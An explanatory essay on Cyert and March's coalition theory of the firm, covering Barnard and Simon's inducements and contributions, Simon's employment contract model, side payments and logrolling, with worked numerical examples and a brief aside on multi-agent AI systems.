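# The business firm as a political coalition bargaining over goals

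## What the coalition theory says and what it replaced

The coalition theory of the firm explains where a company's goals come from. Richard Cyert, an economist, and James March, a political scientist, developed it at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh in the 1950s. March published "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" in 1962, and the two published *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* in 1963. In their view, a firm is a coalition of the people and groups whose cooperation it needs and whose demands it must partly meet, including managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers. These members want different things and bargain over them. The firm has no goal of its own. What outsiders take for its goals are the terms the members have settled on for now, and those terms may contradict one another.

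Cyert and March were arguing against a much simpler picture, which most economists used then and many still use.

### The firm as a single rational person

In the late nineteenth century American courts accepted that a corporation is, for certain legal purposes, a person. Social scientists made a similar move. Hart (2008), in *The Political Theory of the Firm*, describes how they treat the firm "as if" it were an individual and "as if" that individual were rational. This individual knows what it wants, can work out what it must give up to get it, and carries out its decisions exactly. In economic theory a person may want anything, including intangible things, but the firm wants only profit, because profit determines whether the business grows, shrinks or survives.

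In the simplest textbook case the firm chooses how much to produce. If R(q) is the revenue from selling q units and C(q) is the cost of making them, profit is

π(q) = R(q) − C(q),

and the firm picks the q that makes π largest. In the ordinary case it raises output as long as one more unit brings in more than it costs, and stops when the two are equal. Nobody who works for the company appears in the formula. There is no sales manager who would like fuller shelves and no foreman who would like a steadier schedule.

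Profit serves here as a utility function, a numerical scale that ranks all outcomes so that choosing means picking the highest number. The numbers need only represent an order, with u(x) at least as large as u(y) exactly when the chooser likes x at least as much as y. Such a scale can exist only if the chooser's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For a finite list of options, these conditions are also sufficient, because one can sort the list from worst to best and number the options in that order, giving ties the same number.

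A single numerical scale can represent a board's preferences only if they are transitive and complete. Suppose a board prefers a new plant to a price cut, a price cut to a higher dividend, and a higher dividend to a new plant. Whichever it picks, it would rather have had one of the others, and no assignment of numbers can represent that. Or suppose the directors cannot say whether a safer plant is better than a larger market share, worse, or just as good. Any numbers assigned to the two would imply a comparison that the directors have not made.

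The economist Anthony Downs included both conditions in his definition of a rational man in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). He added that such a man always takes the highest-ranked option open to him and always decides the same way when he faces the same alternatives. He then extended the definition from individuals to political parties and interest groups. Cyert and March refused to extend it to business firms. If a firm cares only about profit, its preferences meet both conditions automatically, because any two sums of money can be compared and the order of numbers is transitive. An economist who assumes this does not have to show that the people in the firm could ever agree on a ranking.

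Hart grants that the popular picture of the firm as a single-minded profit seeker may rest on demonstrably false assumptions, but he still credits it with significant findings. He cites American data showing that the more a company spends on lobbying, the lower its effective tax rate, which is roughly what one would expect of a profit seeker. But he also cites a researcher who followed eleven Washington lobbyists, several of them company employees, and found that they had a good deal of freedom to pursue their own policy preferences, sometimes in tension with what their employers wanted. Hart suggests that the single-minded firm may be a special case in which the aims of everybody acting for the company happen to agree. Economists were reluctant to give up the older view. As late as 1975, George Stigler of the University of Chicago wrote that it was "essentially inconceivable (but not impossible)"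 that the theory of utility maximizing was wrong.

### Carnegie in the 1950s

The first doubts at Carnegie were about whether people could calculate as well as economic theory assumed. Herbert Simon, who had trained as a political scientist, published *Administrative Behavior* in 1947 and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) opens with the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his surroundings thoroughly, has stable preferences and can compute which option ranks highest. Simon thought that no actual person came close. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains his view that people's rationality is "bounded", because information about the alternatives is costly to get and the consequences of many decisions can't be known in advance. People therefore rely on rules of thumb and settle for an option that is good enough, which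 Simon called satisficing. He saw this idea as belonging to economics, and began his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), by recalling that the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had called economics a psychological science.

Simon, Cyert and March all worked at Carnegie's new business school, the Graduate School of Industrial Administration. Its first dean, George Leland Bach, wanted economists who could apply theory to real situations. The Ford Foundation, which was then trying to build up a broad behavioral science, paid for much of the research. Augier's *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* describes colleagues who all discussed each other's work despite "varying degrees of admiration for the idea of rationality". Their views on rationality differed widely. Their colleague John Muth's theory of rational expectations assumes that people forecast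 about as well as the available information allows, which is close to the opposite of Simon's view.

Cyert and March began studying the inside of the firm through an economic problem, how companies set prices in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Where there are many sellers, a company that prices badly goes under, and an economist can ignore how it reached its price. Where there are few, each has some latitude, and the way a company makes decisions may affect what its customers pay. Cyert and March wrote a series of papers on oligopoly pricing, saw the outline of a book in them, and in 1958 signed a one-page publishing agreement with a deadline of 1960, which they missed by three years. A group of graduate students helped, among them Oliver Williamson, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on why firms exist alongside markets. The book included a computer model of two competing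 firms, which Augier and Michael Prietula, in *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* (2007), call arguably the first computational model to use organizational concepts in a substantial theory.

Meanwhile, March and Simon were writing *Organizations* (1958), an inventory of what the social sciences knew about organizations. The two books overlap heavily in people and ideas. Augier (2013), in *Behavioral theory of the firm*, finds the more substantial difference in their treatment of conflicts of interest, which get a chapter in *Organizations* but are much more central to the 1963 book. She also cautions against reading Cyert and March as out to demolish standard economics. They wanted a theory for studying how firms decide, which price theory, used to compare market equilibria, was not designed to explain. So they replaced the standard picture of the decision maker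 inside the firm, but left economists free to keep using that simpler picture for questions about whole markets.

### The executive as a political broker

March addressed his 1962 article to political scientists and began by complaining about how the disciplines had divided their work. Political scientists studied governments and what happens close to them, so they ignored the business firm except when it entered politics. Economists in practice studied only markets, so they ignored political systems. As a result, neither discipline examined how people with rival interests inside a company reach joint decisions. March proposed to study the company as one would study a legislature or a party.

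Textbooks barely mention the executive, or treat him as the person who does the maximizing. March describes him as a "political broker" who holds a working majority together by finding terms that enough of the members will accept. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes March as saying that the executive cannot "solve the problem of conflict by simple payments to the participants", nor by combining payments with an agreement on some higher goal.

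Owners cannot make a firm single-minded just by deciding what it is for and paying everyone else enough to go along. A salary buys a person's attendance and a fair amount of obedience, but he still cares what the company does next, because its next decision may settle whose department grows, whose skills stay valuable and whose customers get served first. To buy out those interests, the owners would have to list every future decision and put a price on each. In the modern version of this argument, Gibbons, an economist at MIT, says that decisions inside organizations are often not contractible, meaning that the parties cannot write them into an agreement that an outsider could check and enforce. Members therefore ask for other things besides cash, such as authority or promises about policy. Tying pay more closely to results doesn't help much either. Gibbons quotes Bengt Holmström, who spent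 25 years studying the economics of incentives and concluded that strong financial incentives within firms "can be very dysfunctional".

Everyone in a company may sincerely share the higher goal of making it prosper and still disagree about how much stock to hold. The sales manager thinks the company needs full warehouses to prosper, so that no customer has to wait, while the finance director thinks it needs nearly empty ones, because stock ties up cash. The shared goal is too general to settle the disagreement. It may even make it worse, since both can now defend their own departments' interests in the name of the whole company.

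If that is right, much of a manager's job is dealing with people inside the coalition. Cyert and March had the impression, which they did not present as a measurement, that most managers put much more time and energy into managing their coalition than into dealing with the outside world.

### The two claims of 1963

Cyert and March's 1963 book rests on two claims that readers tend to confuse. The first is that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." People can share a goal, but the firm has no goals apart from theirs. The second is that a theory of the firm still needs organizational goals, because it has to say what decisions aim at in order to predict prices and output. Cyert and March give these goals their own chapter, "Organizational Goals," and treat them as products of continuous bargaining and learning. Members express the goals as minimum levels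 that a decision has to reach.

The other claim is that "unresolved conflict is a conspicuous feature of organizations", so it is very hard to build a useful theory of how organizations actually decide while insisting that their goals are consistent. Researchers can test this claim by looking for conflict inside a company and by comparing the predictions of a theory that allows for conflict with those of one that does not.

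The claim that firms contain unresolved conflict is separate from the claim that only individuals have goals. A firm could be full of such conflict and still have a goal of its own, as a person can be torn and still want something. Conversely, if all of a firm's members agreed, there would be no conflict, but on Cyert and March's view only the members would have goals. Their observations could directly support the claim about conflict. The claim about goals is closer to philosophy, and evidence of quarrels inside companies will not establish it. Those quarrels do cast doubt on the assumption of complete and transitive preferences. Augier notes that the Carnegie group took seriously the possibility that decision makers face several goals with no common measure, and without a common measure there may be no ranking.

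### Simon's question and March's

Scholars disagree about how far March had moved from Simon by this point. In a 2007 essay, *Administrative Behavior: Laying the Foundations for Cyert and March*, Michael Cohen treats the 1963 book as the culmination of a line that began with Simon's 1947 book. Gibbons sees "a huge difference" between the two men. In his account, Simon asks why organizations are more rational than their members, while March asks why they are less rational.

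Simon's question is how organizations can do things as complex as building aircraft when each person knows little and computes slowly. The answer involves dividing up the work, sending information to those who need it, and giving each person a decision small enough to handle. One can study all of this while assuming that everybody wants the same thing, as economists later did in team theory, where gathering and passing on information uses resources but all the members share one payoff.

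To address March's question, we can drop that supposition and let the members be as clever as we like. Suppose two division heads ask head office for money. If both report their needs honestly, head office spends well and each division gets a benefit of, say, 3. If one exaggerates while the other is honest, the exaggerator gets 4 and the honest one gets 1. If both exaggerate, head office discounts everything it reads, puts some of the money in the wrong place, and each division gets 2. Exaggerating is better for a division whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so both heads exaggerate and each division gets 2 when it could have had 3. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither head has reasoned badly, but an observer who sees only the company will see it waste money on inflated requests.

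Cyert and March had the elements of this account. They expected departments to slant the information they pass on to steer decisions, and they saw that readers would know this and correct for it, so nobody need be fooled. Even so, information is worth less to everybody when everyone has to allow for the motives behind it. In 1981 March and Martha Feldman remarked that one could look at such behavior and conclude that organizations are "systematically stupid", or one could ask why reasonably successful organizations behave this way. Gibbons thinks that economists who study internal organization now ask the second question, and that March's work already contained, almost explicitly, the answer that second-best results are the best one can hope for where interests conflict.

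Gibbons took March's doctoral course in 1983 and says that it changed his life, so his account may be generous to March. He also paired the two questions himself, with the benefit of decades of game theory. He does not claim that March's question replaces Simon's, though he would keep March's if he had to choose one. Organizations can be both more and less rational than the people in them, and finding the net effect in a given case takes both lines of work.

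This reasoning bears on any agent made of parts with their own aims, not only on companies. The Carnegie work was close to computing from the beginning. *Models in a Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert, March and Feigenbaum, 1959) was the first published paper of Edward Feigenbaum, who became a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Engineers now build AI systems from several subagents, which can be described as having goals and which divide a task or negotiate over it. Predicting or controlling such a system would be easier if we knew whether the whole has a utility function, like the textbook firm, or only a standing bargain among its parts. Cyert and March's view of collectivities favors the bargain. *Conflict and Social Agency* (Levi, 1982) sets out a respectable opposing view, that social groups are sometimes agents in their own right, which choose in order to promote given ends and whose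 choices can be judged rational or irrational. That claim alone doesn't settle what a group, or a machine with many parts, would have to be like to qualify as an agent.

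## Why people join a firm and stay in it

A coalition lasts only while its members choose to stay in it, so Cyert and March needed an account of why people join a company and why they don't leave. The account they inherited began with Chester Barnard, the president of the telephone company New Jersey Bell, who published *The Functions of the Executive* in 1938 and said he had drawn its conclusions about incentives almost entirely from observation. Simon built on Barnard's book in *Administrative Behavior*, and March and Simon restated the argument in *Organizations*.

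### The participation condition

Every participant gives the firm something, such as work, capital, materials or custom. Barnard and Simon call this a contribution. What the participant gets back is an inducement, which may be pay but may also be status, influence, security or good company. Mano (1994), in *The Differences between Barnard's and Simon's Concepts of Organization Equilibrium*, traces the idea from Barnard, for whom a person keeps contributing as long as the satisfaction he gets is greater than the sacrifice he makes. In March and Simon's version, participant i stays as long as

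Iᵢ ≥ Cᵢ,

where Iᵢ is the value of the inducements and Cᵢ the value of the contributions. Each participant does the valuing, by his or her own standards, and counts as the cost of contributing whatever he or she gives up by not going elsewhere.

Suppose an accountant earns 60,000 and has an offer of 65,000 from a company across town. She stays if her colleagues and her short commute are worth more than 5,000 to her. Her employer cannot tell from the payroll how much she values these things, and may lose her without having changed anything if a rival raises its offer. To decide, she only has to compare staying with leaving, and nobody has to compare her satisfaction with anyone else's.

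Simon thought people take part in an organization for different kinds of reasons. In his account, customers want what it produces, stockholders and top executives gain when it grows, and most wage earners gain from their wages, which have little to do with its size. A proposal to expand may therefore please the executives but not interest the workers, even though both groups have good reason to stay.

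### Where the inducements come from

Simon argued that a firm uses one group's contributions to provide another group's inducements. It uses customers' money to pay wages, and employees' work to make the goods that customers want. Barnard and Simon used the term "organizational equilibrium" for an organization's ability to go on providing the inducements that bring in the contributions. *James March and Organization Theory*, a set of lecture notes on March and Simon's postulates, equates this equilibrium with solvency.

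Imagine a company has revenue of 100. Its workers will stay if paid at least 50, its suppliers 25 and its lenders 10. The company must therefore pay out at least 85 to keep them all, which leaves 15. If revenue falls to 80, it cannot hold the coalition together unless the members' prospects elsewhere get worse too. If revenue stays at 100 but another employer offers the workers 60, the minimum rises to 95 and only 5 is left.

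The participation conditions don't determine who gets the surplus of 15. The workers could take all of it and earn 65, the suppliers could take it, or the three groups could split it, and everyone would still stay. In *A Comparison of Organization Theories* (1951), Simon compared this theory with the economist's theory of the firm, in which the firm pays everyone else the minimum and the owner keeps the rest. That rule fixes a single division, whereas many divisions satisfy organizational equilibrium, so predicting the division also requires an account of how the members bargain over the surplus.

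Mano thinks that Simon, unlike Barnard, ignored how an organization creates value. For Barnard, an executive's main work was to increase the surplus. He thought that a little of it comes from exchange, when each side gives up what it values less for what it values more, but that most has to come from coordinating people's work so that the result is worth more than their separate efforts. "To survive, cooperation must itself create a surplus," he wrote. Simon, in Mano's reading, asked only whether total contributions cover total inducements.

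The complaint is fair as a reading of Barnard, though it does not make Simon's condition wrong. A company that coordinates badly cannot cover its inducements, in either man's terms. Barnard's version does show that the example above oversimplifies by putting everything in money. He held that the economic, social and personal benefits an executive has to balance have no common measure, and that judging the balance is a matter of "sense, of feeling of proportions". Simon allowed for some of this when he wrote that contributions must be sufficient in kind as well as in quantity. For example, spare cash will not keep a scientist who is leaving because the company has closed her line of research.

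### Orders that people follow without weighing them

Staying in a firm usually means following orders. Barnard noticed that each employee has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders the employee follows without consciously questioning the authority behind them. A clerk told to file invoices by date instead of by customer will do it, but may stop to think if told to backdate them. Simon adopted the idea and called it the "zone of acceptance".

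On this view, authority depends on the person who receives the order. Barnard said that people treat an order as authoritative only if they understand it, can carry it out, and believe that it is compatible with both the organization's purpose and their own interests as a whole. He also said that the more the inducements exceed the burdens, the wider the zone of orders a person will accept, so somebody who is barely persuaded to stay will accept very few.

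This affects the minimum of 85 in the example. Workers who get exactly 50 will turn up, but they lose nothing if the company dismisses them, so they have little reason to obey an unwelcome order. Suppose one worker's next-best job is worth 1,000 a week to him. At a wage of 1,000, he can refuse any unpleasant task and be no worse off. At 1,020, if he expects to stay another fifty weeks, dismissal would cost him 1,000, and he will put up with a good deal to avoid it. The company may therefore spend part of the 15 on higher wages, so that workers obey orders, before anyone starts to argue over the rest.

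Modern economists reach a similar result. *The firm*, a unit of the free online textbook CORE Econ, starts from the fact that an employment contract does not cover how hard and how well a person works, and points out that firms pay more than the lowest wage that would get people to show up. In the model in Raith's *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work* (2021), dismissal is the employer's only sanction, and the wage must include an "obedience wage premium" to make the job worth keeping. Until 1875, British employers could also have most kinds of worker prosecuted as criminals for breaking a contract. Where leaving can mean prison, we can learn little about people's inducements from the fact that they stay.

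Barnard came to doubt that this was enough. According to *Barnard's Regret*, nearly two decades after his book he thought that moral responsibility might guide people in organizations more powerfully than executive authority does. The article proposes ethical acceptance in place of self-interested indifference. If the clerk complies only out of indifference, a large enough bonus should eventually get him to backdate the invoices. But if he refuses because backdating is fraud, the bonus is irrelevant, and inducements cannot widen the zone of indifference to include it.

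### Simon's model of the employment contract

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared two contracts to explain why someone would agree in advance to obey an employer instead of selling particular services one by one. In a sales contract, the parties agree now on a specific action and a price. In an employment contract, they agree on a wage and a range of actions, and the employer later picks one from the range.

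Suppose an employer will need one of two tasks next month, each equally likely. The needed task will be worth 10 to the employer, and the other 2. The worker would have to be paid at least 3 to do task A and at least 4 to do task B. If they sign a sales contract for A today, the employer's expected benefit is 6, which leaves a gain of 3 for them to share. A contract for B leaves only 2. If the worker instead agrees to do either task on request, the employer always gets 10, the worker requires 3.5 on average, and the gain is 6.5. Some wage will then make both better off than a sale would.

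The advantage arises because the employer does not yet know what he will want, and the worker does not much mind what the task is. If the employer already knew, they might as well agree on the task now, and a worker who minded more would charge heavily for the risk.

The same reasoning explains why an employer may accept limits on his authority. The contract could also cover a task C, which is always worth 11 to the employer and which the worker would not do for less than 12. Once the wage is fixed, the employer has no reason to consider how much the worker dislikes a task, so he will order C every time if the contract allows it. The worker can foresee this and will not sign for less than 12, which leaves the employer with a loss of 1. The employer does better to promise in the contract never to ask for C, because giving up that power lowers the wage he has to pay.

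Raith disagrees in part, finding that the parties should usually keep a costly task in the range if it is sometimes worth doing, because the employer's order reveals how much he wants it and the two can then bargain over an exception. Task C is never worth doing, so the argument for excluding it still holds. Raith also argues that employment does not require many possible tasks. A freelance database specialist can decline a job or ask for more money, while an employed one has agreed to do it at the agreed wage, even if both only ever work on the database.

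Raith's model also shows that an entrepreneur may prefer employment even where buying services one at a time would produce more value overall, because a freelancer can hold out for a better price, while an employee's wage can stay close to the cost of the work. The form of the contract may therefore partly determine how the surplus is divided, and we cannot infer that employment is the more productive arrangement because it is common.

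### Why people leave or hold back

*Organizations* covers the decision to participate and the motivation to produce in separate chapters. The evidence suggests this was wise, since people can contribute less without leaving.

Inducements other than pay can greatly affect whether people leave a firm. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2015), in *Does Working from Home Work?*, studied call-center employees at Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency with 16,000 staff. The company randomly assigned volunteers to work from home or in the office for nine months. The home workers quit at half the rate of the office group, and their performance rose by 13 percent. When Ctrip then let everyone in the experiment choose again, more than half switched. Working from home was evidently an inducement for some and a burden for others, as one would expect if each participant decides what an inducement is worth.

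Whether people stay also depends on what their colleagues earn. Arindrajit Dube, Laura Giuliano and Jonathan Leonard (2019), in *Fairness and Frictions*, used data from a large American retailer whose rules for raises had produced arbitrary pay differences between similar workers. Those who got less were more likely to quit, mostly because their peers had got more. When similar workers received similar raises, the size of the raise had much less effect on quitting.

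Disappointment over pay can reduce effort even among people who stay. Sebastian Kube, Michel André Maréchal and Clemens Puppe (2013), in *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?*, hired students to catalog a library's books after advertising a wage of "presumably" 15 euros an hour. Students who learned on arrival that they would get 10 produced over 20 percent less than those who got 15, while those who got 20 produced no more. The job was short and temporary, so this is weak evidence about careers. Alexandre Mas (2006), in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, found something similar among permanent employees. In New Jersey, an arbitrator settled police pay disputes by choosing either the union's offer or the employer's. Most officers on the losing side did not resign, but in the months after a ruling, police cleared 12 percent more crimes per capita where the union had won than where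 it had lost. Performance fell further the more the award fell short of the union's demand.

### Is the account circular?

If we judge whether an employee's inducements are sufficient only by whether she stays, the participation condition cannot be false, so it doesn't explain why she stays or leaves.

March and Simon argued that researchers have to measure the balance of inducements and contributions separately from the decision to stay. Mano describes their proposal as finding two points on the scale, the point where employees begin to talk about being dissatisfied and the point where they actually leave. These points can differ. A man who complains about his job every evening may keep it for twenty years if he sees no better one, and a contented colleague may leave for an excellent offer. So a researcher can ask people how satisfied they are, find out separately what other jobs are open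 to them, and predict from both who will leave.

The prediction could be proved wrong, which answers the objection, but it broadly holds. If alternatives matter, people should quit less when jobs are scarce, even if their own jobs are no better. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, roughly 2 percent of workers quit in a typical month of 2007, compared with about 1.3 percent a month in late 2009, after the financial crisis. The drop is more likely to reflect scarce jobs than more pleasant work.

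The reply is less successful against particular cases, because the theorist can always add another inducement afterwards. Among the retail workers, for example, a colleague's raise changes neither an employee's own pay nor the jobs open to her elsewhere. A condition stated in those terms predicts that she will stay, but she is more likely to quit. Counting fair treatment among the inducements fixes this and is probably correct, but the theorist then has to measure fairness before making the next prediction. Adding it only after seeing who has left makes the explanation circular again.

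## How bargaining and side payments produce a firm's goals

The company in the earlier example took in 100, needed 85 to keep its workers, suppliers and lenders, and had 15 left over. The participation conditions don't determine who gets the 15. Cyert and March took up this question in the "Organizational Goals" chapter of their 1963 book. They thought that when members bargain over what each will get, they also decide what the company will try to do.

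Cyert and March described the process in three steps. Members first bargain over who belongs to the coalition and on what general terms. Budgets, job divisions and precedents then keep those terms stable. Later, experience changes what the members demand, which reopens part of the bargain. In practice the steps overlap, since a company has to keep buying, making and selling while its members negotiate.

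### From a bargain to a set of goals

Members bargain over the company's policies as well as over money. A lender may want the company to keep its debt below a certain level, a sales manager may want a month's stock in the warehouse, and a union may want an end to night shifts. If the others accept such a demand to keep the member who makes it, it becomes a term of the coalition that later decisions have to respect. Some members press their demands less than others. Cyert and March regarded most shareholders as passive members, who leave policy to others as long as their dividends are good enough. On this view, these shareholders affect policy mainly by requiring the company to earn at least a certain profit.

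A company could not function if its members reopened all these terms every week, so they settle them in forms that last. A budget, for example, fixes how much each department may spend and lets everyone check. INFLIBNET's *Organisational Goals*, an Indian university course text, treats a department's budget share as a constraint and mentions a possible penalty for spending too little as well as too much. A manager who expects to lose whatever he leaves unspent will spend it, and his share will be about the same next year. Managers also enforce one another's budgets, because when the head of production defends hers against the head of sales, she also keeps him within his.

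Dividing up jobs has a similar effect, because people who work on separate things have less to agree about. Gaba and Joseph (2023), in *Content and process*, a review of research on conflict in organizations, describe a dispute at Motorola over a new technology. The corporate office and the division developing it saw it as an opportunity, while an older division saw it as a threat. The two divisions competed for company money and customers, and Motorola eventually separated them. Each could then concentrate on its own technology, even though their markets were similar, and no one had to settle which technology was better.

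Precedent also strongly shapes a firm's goals. Managers rarely reconsider each department's budget from scratch. If the company spent 100 last year and expects to have 102 this year, they mostly take the 100 as settled and argue over the 2. Cyert and March attributed this to the limits on people's time and attention, and concluded that a firm's goals are more stable than bargaining alone would make them.

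Members still raise or lower their demands after comparing what they get with what they used to get and with what similar people get elsewhere. Cyert and March wrote a formula for this adjustment. In good years, demands rise more slowly than revenue, so members come to receive more than it takes to keep them. Cyert and March called this excess organizational slack, and a company can cut it in bad years without losing anyone. New problems also produce new demands. After an accident in the paint shop, for example, the workers ask for a safety rule that nobody had thought about before, and the company adds it to the existing terms.

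### Why inconsistent goals last

Cyert and March thought that because members accept demands in this piecemeal way, they only partly check each new demand against earlier promises, so contradictions are likely. Brunsson (1986) observes that powerful outsiders expect companies to make high profits and also to provide many jobs, good working conditions and little pollution. Companies sometimes try to talk their way out of these conflicting demands, and Brunsson counts industry's public insistence that profit should be its only goal as one such attempt.

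Contradictory demands can coexist for years, mainly because members don't press them all at the same time. For example, the sales staff may want quick deliveries while production managers want long, steady runs. In the spring customers complain about late orders, so the factory interrupts its runs to fill them. By autumn overtime has become expensive and the head of production is complaining, so the factory returns to long runs. Cyert and March compared this to a political organization that responds to pressure from left and right by going first one way and then the other. Nobody ever has to decide how many late deliveries are worth an hour of overtime. Switching back and forth may cost the company more than a compromise held all year.

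Vague goals also make agreement easier. Everyone can accept "serve the customer", just as everyone can want the company to prosper. Disagreement arises when someone turns the goal into a figure, such as delivering 95 percent of orders within three days, and meeting it requires more stock than the finance director will allow.

Taking goals in turn or giving them to different departments fails when one decision has to meet two demands. Gaba and Joseph note that these arrangements avoid coordination problems only where the tasks are separable. A factory can alternate between long and short production runs, but it can't close in the spring and reopen in the autumn to satisfy both sides.

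### Promises that change what there is to divide

Cyert and March used the term "side payment" for anything a coalition member receives for agreeing, including money, personal treatment, authority and policy. INFLIBNET gives the example of a company that funds a research project to keep a scientist. The project is a side payment to the scientist, and it also commits the company to a line of research. Cyert and March thought a significant number of side payments are policy commitments like this one. They therefore rejected the idea that members are merely sharing out "a fixed, transferable booty", and described side payments as "the central process of goal specification".

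The Shapley value is a standard method in game theory for dividing a fixed total among the members of a coalition. Each member gets the average of what he or she adds to the total, taken over every order in which the members could join. If a designer can earn 2 alone, a factory owner can earn 4 alone, and together they can earn 10, the designer adds 2 when she joins first and 6 when she joins second, so she gets 4 and the owner gets 6.

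The calculation starts from known totals, and Gibbons points out that it assumes decisions can be set by enforceable contracts. If they could, members could agree on a plan and share the proceeds in cash. Often they can't, so members compensate one another through the decisions themselves, which affect how much there will be to share. He gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor some fields, such as strategy and organizations, over others, such as finance and accounting. The promise rewards some professors and also determines what kind of school it will be.

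Suppose the managers of the company that takes in 100 could close an old plant, and that keeping it open would cut revenue to 94. The workers value keeping the plant as much as 10 of pay, so if the managers promise to keep it open, the workers will stay for 40 in cash instead of 50. The company then needs 40 for the workers, 25 for the suppliers and 10 for the lenders, which leaves a surplus of 94 − 75 = 19, up from 15. The gain of 4 is the 10 that the promise is worth to the workers minus the 6 it costs the company. If the workers valued the promise at only 5, the surplus would fall to 14, and the managers would do better to close the plant and pay the full 50 in cash.

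An outsider who watched the company's decisions would now say that its goals are to make money and to keep people employed in the town where the plant stands. The company acquired the second goal without anyone planning it, when the managers accepted it to get a lower wage bill.

The promise then affects decisions that have little to do with wages. The managers will turn down a machine that would let the other plants take over all the old plant's work, and they will repair a leaking roof that they would otherwise have left alone. Suppose orders for the plant's product fall two years later, so that keeping it open costs 12 a year instead of 6. A finance director who looks only at revenue will want to close it and save 12. But the workers would then want their 50 again, so closing it would save only 2. The managers would also first have to persuade the workers to release them from the promise.

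This reasoning depends on the workers trusting a promise that a court may not enforce. The managers could break it in an ordinary year, while the wage bill is still 40, and have 100 − 75 = 25 left instead of 19, a gain of 6. But the workers would not accept a promise in place of pay again, and the surplus in every later year would be 15 instead of 19. Managers who expect to stay for another two years would lose 8 to gain 6, so they have much more reason to keep their word than managers who are about to sell the company. Budgets and job divisions also make the promise harder to break, because it is harder to abandon a plant quietly once it has its own budget and manager.

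*Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports a laboratory test of such promises. One player could offer another a payment to avoid a conflict that would be costly for both. In theory, players should make and accept these offers if they are binding, and nobody should offer anything if they are not. Binding offers reduced conflict, though players rejected 30 percent of them. Non-binding offers also reduced it, but by less. So people place some trust in promises that are worthless in theory, and they have better reason to do so inside a company, where they usually deal with one another for years.

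Some theorists think a well-designed firm can neutralize side payments. *Side Payments in Marketing* models a company whose salespeople rate the staff who support them, which gives the support staff a reason to pay for better ratings. The company can foresee this, so it adjusts how strongly each group's rewards depend on results, then adjusts fixed pay, and loses no profit. This seems right for favors between two groups of employees under one owner's pay scheme. But the solution requires an owner who stands outside the bargaining, knows what he wants and designs the rewards. At the plant, the managers who would design the rewards are parties to the deal.

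### Logrolling and wishes near the middle

Members can also offer one another support as a side payment, backing a proposal they don't care for in return for backing on one they do. Legislators call this logrolling. Suppose a company's heads of production, sales and finance decide by majority vote. Production wants a new machine and sales wants a showroom. Each project is worth 5 to the head who wants it and leaves each of the others worse off by 2, because it tightens their budgets. They would reject both projects if they voted on them separately. If production and sales agree to support each other, each gains 5 and loses 2, while finance loses 4, so the three together gain 2.

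Production and sales would make the same deal if each project cost each of the others 4, since both would still gain 1. Finance would then lose 8, and the three together would be worse off by 6. The promise about the plant increased the total because the people who bore its cost took part in the bargain. When some of the cost falls on people outside the deal, those making it have no reason to check whether the total rises or falls.

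Logrolling works because members care about different things, a point March later made central to his account of coalitions. *Bringing Politics Back In* (Levinthal and Pham, 2024) recounts his 1994 argument that people dividing up money want strictly opposing things, but people deciding on a policy, such as a budget or an advertising strategy, ordinarily don't. Their demands may overlap, or each may be indifferent to what the other wants. A member who already wants what the others want strengthens a coalition without anyone having to give something up to include her. March concluded that people whose wishes are close to the "center of gravity" of the rest of the system have a considerable advantage, and that people whose wishes lie far from it will experience "persistent powerlessness".

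To see why, suppose the same three department heads have to decide how many days' stock to hold. Finance wants 20 days, production 50 and sales 60. Production and sales will vote for 50 over any lower figure, and production and finance will vote for 50 over any higher one. The company therefore holds 50 days' stock, and the head of production gets what she wants without offering anyone anything. The head of finance could get 40 only by giving one of the others something in return. If the head of production came to want 90 days, the company would settle on 60, and she would lose her influence even though her job and her vote had not changed.

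### Can the account predict who wins?

One can object that this account fits any goals if a firm's goals are whatever the winning coalition agreed on and the winning coalition is whoever turned out to win. To predict a firm's goals, a theory has to identify the winners beforehand.

To predict what a coalition will decide, one must know at least which groups can make a decision without everybody else. *Coalitions and Group Decision Making* starts from this idea in its experiments, and gives the example of a three-person executive committee in which any two members can set policy. But the rule may not be enough. Suppose the members, A, B and C, have 12 to divide. A and B agree to take 6 each. C, who has nothing, offers B 7 and keeps 5, and B accepts. A now has nothing and offers C 6, which is more than C was getting. The excluded member can upset any agreement between the other two in this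 way, so the voting rule alone is not enough to predict who will end up with what.

Cyert and March partly answered this objection. To predict prices and output, they started from the goals a company already had instead of deriving them from its members' power, and they relied on budgets and precedent to keep those goals from changing much in the meantime. The objection therefore does little to weaken a forecast of next year's output, but it is much more serious for anyone who wants to know why the company has these goals and not others. On that question the account makes only fairly general predictions. Evidence against it would include companies regularly drawing up their budgets from scratch, or managers finding that they could buy out people's views on policy with cash.

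Levinthal and Pham get sharper predictions by adding a rule about who wins. They simulate a company whose divisions sell in different markets. Head office makes two either-or choices, one about a policy for the whole company, such as which core technology to invest in, and one about how to judge the divisions, for example by growth or by net income. Each division keeps adjusting its own policies to fit these choices. In the political version of the company, each division favors whatever suits it best, and its preference has the weight

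wᵢ = πᵢ / (π₁ + π₂ + … + πₘ),

where πᵢ is the performance of division i and m is the number of divisions. A division that produces 40 percent of the company's results thus has 40 percent of the say. In the other version, a well-meaning leader with limited foresight picks whatever looks best for the company as a whole. Levinthal and Pham then make one market grow and watch how the company responds.

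When the divisions' interests conflict only mildly or moderately, a political company adapts better than one whose leader chooses the strategy. Every division has fitted its policies to the current strategy, so the strategy keeps looking good to the leader until it fits the market very badly. In the political company, a small shift of power toward the growing division can be enough to change the strategy. When interests conflict sharply, the political company adapts worse. The strongest divisions' preferred strategy also improves their results, which adds to their power, so they can stay in charge after the market has changed.

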